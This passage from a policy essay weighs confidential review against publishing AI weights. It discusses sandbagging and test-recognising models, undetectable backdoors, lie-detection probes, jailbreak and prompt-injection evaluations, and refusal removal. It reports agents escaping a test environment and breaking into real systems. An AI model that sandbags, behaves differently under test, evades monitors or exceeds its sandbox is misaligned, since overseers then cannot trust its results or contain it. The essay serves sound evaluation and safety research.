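Even this support is limited. Only one blue team took part, and abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model withholds strategically. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat the probes, so internal methods might do worse against a developer that did.

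### Why absence is hard to prove

Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if it shows that capability in response to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the answer. To say that a model lacks a capability is therefore to make a claim about every reasonable prompt, including those no one has thought of. The claim is broader still if an outsider might fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or build it into an agent. Full access to the weights lets an evaluator test many more of these possibilities, but not all of them.

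An evaluator with the weights can make a serious attempt to train a model to be dangerous and report how far the attempt got. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker might and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

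The altered models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to what other open models could already do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests of the larger model and concluded that it did not reach High even after this training. The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

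This is much better evidence than a record of refused prompts, because refusals show almost nothing about what someone could do after fine-tuning. But it covers only a particular attempt with the methods and tools of August 2025, and a more skilful attempt, or a later one with better tools, might get further. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

An outside verifier would find this experiment hard to match even with the weights, because OpenAI used its own engineers and its own training system, which it calls "field-leading". A small institute that fine-tuned the same model less skilfully might fail to bring out a capability and wrongly conclude that the model lacked it.

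### Why good behaviour is harder to predict

An evaluator who knows everything a model can do still has to work out how it will behave. Tests are poor evidence of this if the model can recognise them and act differently, and models are fairly good at recognising them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 when the model was working as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

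Internal access helps reveal when a model recognizes that it is being tested. An evaluator who reads only the answers learns of this when the model mentions it, and *EvalDetectBench* notes that models without a written reasoning stage do so less than 1% of the time. Activations are more informative. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites this adjustment as a remedy that requires internal access.

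However, a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. The same review of the field cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are under test, it has little effect on what they do. Detecting recognition with a probe is therefore a reason for evaluators to be careful with the results, but it does not show what the model would have done otherwise.

Lie detection seems more direct but has a similar weakness. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on four language models that had been instructed to lie. Detectors with 100 examples and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, while detectors with 3,000 examples and no internal layer scored 0.90. With full access and all the examples, the average score reached 0.99. But on kinds of lies that the detectors had not seen in training, the average dropped to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure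 picks an answer it would not otherwise give, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more examples of the original kind of lie often made these results worse.

That drop is serious for verifiers, because they can train a detector only on lies that someone has already caught or staged. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that probes vary between models and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

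Evaluators with the weights can also fine-tune a model to change what it believes about its situation, then observe how it responds. *Propensities Please* (2026) did this with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The researchers gave it a harmless data-analysis test but told it that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. They concluded that a model might sandbag in such circumstances. They acknowledge that this shows a tendency and does not prove that the model underperformed on any real test. The fine-tuned model also differs somewhat from the one the verifier set out to judge.

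### Backdoors that full access would miss

Better tools might narrow these gaps, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that they could ever close completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues considered a malicious developer who plants a backdoor with a secret trigger in a classifier. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one. In symbols, if M is the clean model, M′ the altered one, and D any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then

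|Pr[D(M′) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. The test is almost exactly as likely to raise the alarm over a clean model as over an altered one.

If the evaluator can only query the model, a developer can plant such a backdoor in any model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. The result is a reason not to rely on queries, since someone who could read the weights might notice the backdoor.

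Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the evaluator sees the architecture, every weight and the training data but still cannot find the backdoor. The malicious developer follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. This proof covers far fewer models. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), it applies to certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, and its main version assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE).

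According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result holds only for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and they did not test it on any real architecture. Modern language models are very different from these networks. Later researchers extended the idea to language models with a cryptographic technique that disguises how a program works, but their constructions are far too inefficient for practical use.

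If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a universal test that could certify any model as free of backdoors from its weights and data alone. It does not suggest that today's models contain backdoors no one could find. A verifier who suspects the developer of bad faith would need evidence of how the model was trained as well as its weights.

### What custody adds to good inspection

Most of the gains in these experiments came from fine-tuning a model or reading its activations, and inspection access allows both. Casper and colleagues call the fullest form of inspection access through an interface "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison, it allows every white-box technique they discuss except copying the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the studies that brought out harmful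 behaviour by fine-tuning did so through developers' own interfaces.

Having the weights of all five models was not enough for the blue team in the British game either. It misjudged three of them, partly because it ran out of time. More weeks and a better method would have helped it more than the weights did.

Custody of the weights frees evaluators from depending on the developer's decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders' access is still at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at the company's offices, but they could not query the main model involved. Investigators with their own copy could have queried it.

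A verifier with custody can also try techniques that an interface's designers did not foresee. This is an advantage while methods are changing so quickly, and Casper and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how to make an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. They suggest that auditors could get much of the same freedom by working on the model directly in a secure room at the developer's premises. Custody also lets a verifier return to the same model years later with better tools. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to a fixed version for repeat evaluations like this. A developer could provide that access by preserving the model on its own servers.

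A verifier who holds the weights also knows that the answers come from that file and not from a substitute behind an interface, but custody does not establish that the file matches the model in public use. A verifier working alone may, however, lose the developer's help. Casper and colleagues point out that the code and settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months to get right, and that auditors work far more efficiently when they can use the developer's. Evaluators would probably learn more about what a model can do from a long inspection with fine-tuning, full activations and the developer's engineers on hand than from a copy of the weights without the engineers' help.

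## Scrutiny by the public compared with review by a few experts

A single team has a limited stock of ideas for examining a model, however deep its access. Supporters of publication argue that a large, open group of examiners will notice what any one team overlooks. They take the idea from open-source software, whose code anyone may read. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, they will soon find almost any fault and someone will see how to fix it. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* applies this to AI, asserting that sharing a model with millions of people spreads the burden of verifying it.

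The argument has four premises. Many people must actually look, and they must look independently enough that they don't all miss the same things. They must be able to recognise a flaw, and someone must be able to repair it.

### The record in software

Finding bugs helps attackers as well as defenders. The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test triggers bug i with a small probability Eᵢ. If the testers remove each bug they trigger, bug i survives t tests with a probability of about e^(−Eᵢt). The chance that an attacker's next attempt triggers a surviving bug is then about

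Σᵢ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K is roughly constant for a large program whose bugs vary widely in obscurity. Now suppose the owner hides the code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find for testers and attackers alike. Each Eᵢ becomes Eᵢ/λ, and the sum becomes

Σᵢ (Eᵢ/λ) e^(−Eᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The λ cancels out because attackers have more trouble finding each remaining bug, but testers have also left more bugs behind. Which system is safer in practice depends on whatever upsets this balance, such as a vendor that is slow to issue fixes.

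Confidential sharing is meant to give reviewers an advantage over attackers, because only the reviewers get full access. Anderson's formula extends to this case. If the reviewers run t₁ tests with full access, the attacker's chance is about K/(λt₁), compared with K/t₂ for a published system that the public has tested t₂ times. The confidential system is safer when λt₁ is greater than t₂. If secrecy made flaws 50 times harder for attackers to find (λ = 50), the two systems would be equally safe when the reviewers ran one-fiftieth as many tests as the public. But if the weights leaked, λ would fall to 1, and the attackers would have a model that only a few people had tested.

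Anderson's model assumes that testing happens, but the Heartbleed bug showed that it may not. The bug was in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 failed to check the length of a certain kind of request, so an attacker could make a server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but nobody reported them until April 2014. The project had very little money and only a handful of regular developers, and hardly any of the millions of people who depended on the code were examining it.

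Two teams, one at Google and one at the Finnish company Codenomicon, then found the bug independently at around the same time. That may have been chance, or it may mean that finding such bugs depends more on skilled people having new testing methods than on how many people read the code.

The xz backdoor of 2024 is a less clear case, since both sides cite it. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks after its release, when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He could trace the delay to its cause because the code was open, and Linux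 distributors withdrew the affected versions before most users had installed them.

However, Freund found the attack because he noticed strange behaviour and had the skill and patience to pursue it, not because he was reviewing xz. The attacker had hidden the harmful code inside compressed test files, which programmers rarely read, and had left part of the mechanism out of the public code repository. This is a discouraging precedent for AI models, because weights consist entirely of data that nobody can read line by line.

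### What outsiders have found in open models

Researchers with public weights have nevertheless made important discoveries. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) introduced the method of switching off a model's refusals and showed that it worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Without public weights, the researchers could have run the same experiment on developers' own servers, but only with an agreement from every company whose models they wanted to study. The result is convincing largely because it held across so many models.

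Outsiders also test for things that a developer would be unlikely to ask a reviewer to check. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1. It tested the downloaded model so that filters on DeepSeek's service would not affect the results. The model wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time when a request contained no political or other unusual details, and about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. An evaluator running standard tests for weapons knowledge or hacking would have had no reason to mention Tibet.

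CAISI used the same freedom for a more conventional evaluation, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read during a task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones.

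CAISI is a small group of government specialists, so its findings depended little on how many people could examine the model. Publishing the weights mattered because DeepSeek could not then choose who tested the model, limit the tests or keep the results private.

People do examine open models, but not all of them equally. Few academic groups can afford to run a model with trillions of parameters, so many study smaller ones and hope the results carry over. Flaws are also harder to recognize in weights than in software. A programmer who reads the faulty lines in OpenSSL can see the missing check, whereas a researcher usually needs an idea of what to test before anything in the weights looks wrong.

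Whether a flaw in a published model gets fixed depends on whom it hurts. A company whose AI agent follows a stranger's instructions has good reason to install a better version. A malicious user who benefits from a weak safeguard will keep the flawed copy, and nobody can recall it. Publicly exposing a weak safeguard therefore warns defenders and helps the developer improve its next model, but it also shows attackers that they can exploit the copies they already have.

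### What METR saw at Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. These reviews are the best available record of what a few outsiders can learn in confidence, although METR mainly checked the company's evidence and reasoning and did not examine the weights.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against their users or developer with disastrous results. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its alignment tests. It also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR considered important. One was that training had put little pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic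 first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report.

An outsider with the weights would have struggled to discover this, because it concerns how Anthropic trained the model. The review also improved the report overall. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without putting them into words that a monitor would catch. METR managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and could not directly verify the company's estimates of computing power.

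Anthropic discovered another mistake while preparing for a reviewer. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

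METR's agreement with Anthropic has sometimes depended partly on public evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that the model could not automate research in any field. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

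The public therefore contributed to these confidential reviews by using a closed product. Millions of people could notice serious misbehaviour, or use the model without noticing any, even though its weights were not published. A model that only the developer's staff can use has no such record of public use, so reviewers have to be more cautious about it.

The reviews of November 2026 show the benefits and drawbacks of confidentiality most clearly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores on a broad index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times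 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the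 acceleration overall. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Publishing the weights of a finished model would have revealed none of these private estimates. However, readers have to take much of METR's analysis on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces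 a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as necessary to avoid giving others "a roadmap".

Reviews don't always need this much redaction. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, except where the text marks it, none of the companies withheld information that was important to the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November reviewers saw far more material but could share less of it with readers.

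### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation helps to separate the number of reviewers from their skill. The figures are invented for illustration. If n people search independently and each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 200 outsiders each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. For five experts with a 30% chance each, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The outsiders as a group do slightly better, even though each expert is 30 times as likely to succeed as each outsider.

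In reality, researchers read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose the 200 outsiders use only 20 different methods, and everyone using a given method finds the same flaws. The outsiders are then equivalent to 20 independent reviewers, and their chance of finding a flaw falls to 18%. If the five experts use only two methods, their chance falls to 51%, and the outsiders would need 71 methods to match it.

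A shared blind spot instead limits what a group can find, however many people it has. Suppose that half of all flaws can't be detected by any method in use, and that each person is twice as likely as before to find each of the others. An outsider's average chance of finding a flaw is still 1% and an expert's is still 30%, but neither group's chance can exceed 50%.

| Assumption | 200 outsiders | Five experts |
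|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches independently | 87% | 83% |
| The outsiders share 20 methods and the experts share two | 18% | 51% |
| Half of all flaws are invisible to everyone | 49% | 49% |

The case for public scrutiny therefore depends on how varied the reviewers are. A sixth expert with the same blind spot as the others would raise the experts' 49% chance by less than half a percentage point, while one with the same 30% chance but an unrelated method would raise it to 65%.

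Experts with confidential access can also report flaws before the developer decides whether to release the model, while the public can start searching only after the weights are published. If both groups searched independently, the chance that at least one would find the flaw would be 98%, but the chance of finding it in time to stop the release would still be the experts' 83%.

### What publication adds, and possible substitutes

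Even perfect confidential review would not let a sceptical outsider repeat the work. Anyone who doubts CAISI's figures for DeepSeek, perhaps because CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, can run the models, but someone who doubts METR's November estimate can only ask Anthropic for access. A second team could partly remedy this by analysing the same confidential evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. Readers would still have to trust both teams, but they would learn whether the verdict depended on one group's judgement.

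Publishing the weights also lets people whom nobody selected study the model and raise unplanned questions. Rotating panels could supply some of that variety if the organisers replaced reviewers regularly and chose newcomers for their different methods. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. This is a modest start, since it involved only two people, both from similar organisations. Rotation also has drawbacks, because each new reviewer has to learn the developer's systems and becomes another person who knows its secrets.

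A developer can use bounties to recruit many outside testers without releasing the model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and failed. Anthropic then opened a demonstration of a newer version to the public. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This doesn't show that the second group was better, because the first version also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to break. The trials do show that strangers can test a safeguard thoroughly through query access, although the developer still chooses the question they work on.

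Safe harbours would protect researchers who choose their own questions. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. That protection would have been enough for someone to ask a closed model for code for a factory in Tibet, provided the service's filters did not interfere. Arditi and colleagues would have needed more access because they had to alter the models' internal activity.

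For research like theirs, Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers white-box access, and its Tinker service already lets customers fine-tune hosted models with their own data and training methods. The company can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. With such access, many more people than could sit on a panel would be able to study a model in fair depth, but someone would still decide whom to admit, and a developer might be slow to admit its harshest critics.

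## Proliferation: what withholding the weights prevents, and for how long

Withholding a model's weights can stop people from copying them, but it does not stop another developer from training a model with the same capabilities.

Suppose a company withholds a model that can write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Let X be the number of months until its weights leak, and L the number of months until someone publishes a model that is equally good at writing exploits. Attackers with no other source then have to wait

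min(X, L)

months. Perfect security would make X infinite, but the wait would still be only L. The lag between closed and open models therefore limits what confidentiality can achieve, and a theft from the verifier could only shorten the wait.

### What people can do with a published model

The developer of a closed model can identify its customers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and replace a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In their 2026 review of open-weight safeguards, Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall. Even after release, a developer can slow an open model's spread by halting downloads and can offer a safer replacement to make it obsolete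 sooner, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute.

People also strip out the safeguards quickly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals appeared after its release. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

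Hackers use open models too. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) saw people in Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). These reports are evidence of misuse, though the hackers might have managed with another tool.

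### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, they would have much less reason to withhold weights. One approach is to train a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge and resist attempts to restore it. Papers proposing such defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

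The other approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, without significantly reducing performance. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

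Even a filtered model might not delay an attacker for long. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training examples, and nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers put a relevant textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, and it did not work.

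Filtering seems to suit biology better than hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and would struggle to work out for itself. In hacking, attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge of software flaws. Developers can still choose not to train models for hacking. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for finding security flaws, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had intended. Tencent and Moonshot AI have since reduced the offensive abilities of new models before releasing them. A verifier could usefully test whether fine-tuning would bring those abilities back.

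### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a lag of around three months. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

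The lag in hacking looks longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports how two Chinese models did on 70 short security tasks and in attacks on several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and about as well on the networks as Opus 4.5 (the previous November). AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by more than that on the main network, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

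These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months could be closer to eight.

An average also hides large differences between abilities. GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a general index of capability, but in Z.ai's own tests it scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. ExploitBench is a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so with an average of 20. Yet in one of ten attempts,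 Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this is weak evidence about well-protected companies. For a verifier, L has to be the lag in the ability that makes a model dangerous, which may be much longer or shorter than the general lag.

### What a few months can buy

A short delay helps if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Those fixes will still protect users when attackers have an equally capable model.

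Fixing a flaw also creates a risk, because attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw before every user has installed the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits from them. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, had turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differed, so they do not give a precise lag, but they suggest that a restricted model's ability became widely available within months. Software makers therefore need to use the head start both to find old bugs and to deliver updates faster.

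Defences against biological misuse would probably take longer to build. For example, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Many suppliers would have to change their practices, and four months is not much time for that.

Withholding delays attackers much longer when all the leading developers do it, because L depends on how far the best developer still willing to publish lags behind. L hardly changes if one company stops publishing while its closest rivals carry on, but if they all stop, attackers have to wait for a weaker developer to catch up. There are signs of such a shift. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, after China's government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. The lags measured in 2026 partly reflect which companies chose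 to publish, and could grow if more of them withhold their weights.

The way developers justify publication may also shorten the lag. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both published models after concluding that the models added little to the risk from existing open ones. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but if every developer compares its model only with those already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Özcan and colleagues object that this approach is "based on a moving target".

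### Imitation through outputs

A developer can keep its weights secret and still help competitors by selling access to the model. In a technique called distillation, a competitor collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. If the competitor can see the probability pᵢ that the stronger model gives to each possible next token, it can adjust its own model's probabilities qᵢ to minimise

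−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If it sees only text, it learns which token the stronger model picked each time and needs many more examples to estimate the probabilities. Hiding them therefore slows distillation but does not prevent it.

Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is speculation, but it would make sense if the model had learned from closed systems whose safeguards blocked dangerous answers.

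Sharing a model with a verifier adds little to the risk of distillation, since a few weeks of testing produce far fewer answers than a commercial service. A model that only verifiers and the developer's staff can query is hard to distil, but it brings in no revenue from customers. Withholding the weights does not stop customers from distilling a model that is on sale, so the developer has to limit distillation by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk.

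### What withholding costs

Withholding a model's weights disadvantages ordinary users, as well as researchers who need to alter the weights. AISI notes that an organisation can build on an open model knowing that no provider will change or discontinue it. Open models are also often cheaper. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the least capable of these models.

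Governments value open models as protection against dependence on foreign suppliers. Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Confidential sharing would not provide this protection. A Canadian institute with full access to an American model could tell the government whether the model was safe, but Canadian companies would still need the American developer's permission to use it.

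Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, expertise would become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it publishes open models and sells a fine-tuning service. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that government restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Epoch's Firefox result makes Cato's judgement harder to accept for the most capable models, but it does not remove the concern about concentrated power.

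Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but acknowledge that evidence specific to open-weight models is limited.

### Delayed and staged release

A developer can let a verifier examine a model before publishing the weights. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3. It began selling access on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that the company warned organisations about flaws before releasing the weights. Because Z.ai had announced the timetable at launch, the review looks more like advance notice to defenders than a real decision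 about whether to publish. It lasted about half the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice expects for most evaluations.

A developer could withhold its weights until other open models match its own in every dangerous ability. Publishing would then give attackers little they did not already have, while researchers and smaller companies would get the model later, but could keep it permanently. The verifier would have to compare the dangerous abilities one by one, because two models with the same general score can differ widely in them, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do.

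Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Trusted defenders use the model first, and some of them then fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Vetted safety researchers study its internals, and the public gets monitored access before the developer considers releasing the weights. As long as it hasn't released them, the developer can withdraw access.

| Option | Costs it reduces | Costs that remain |
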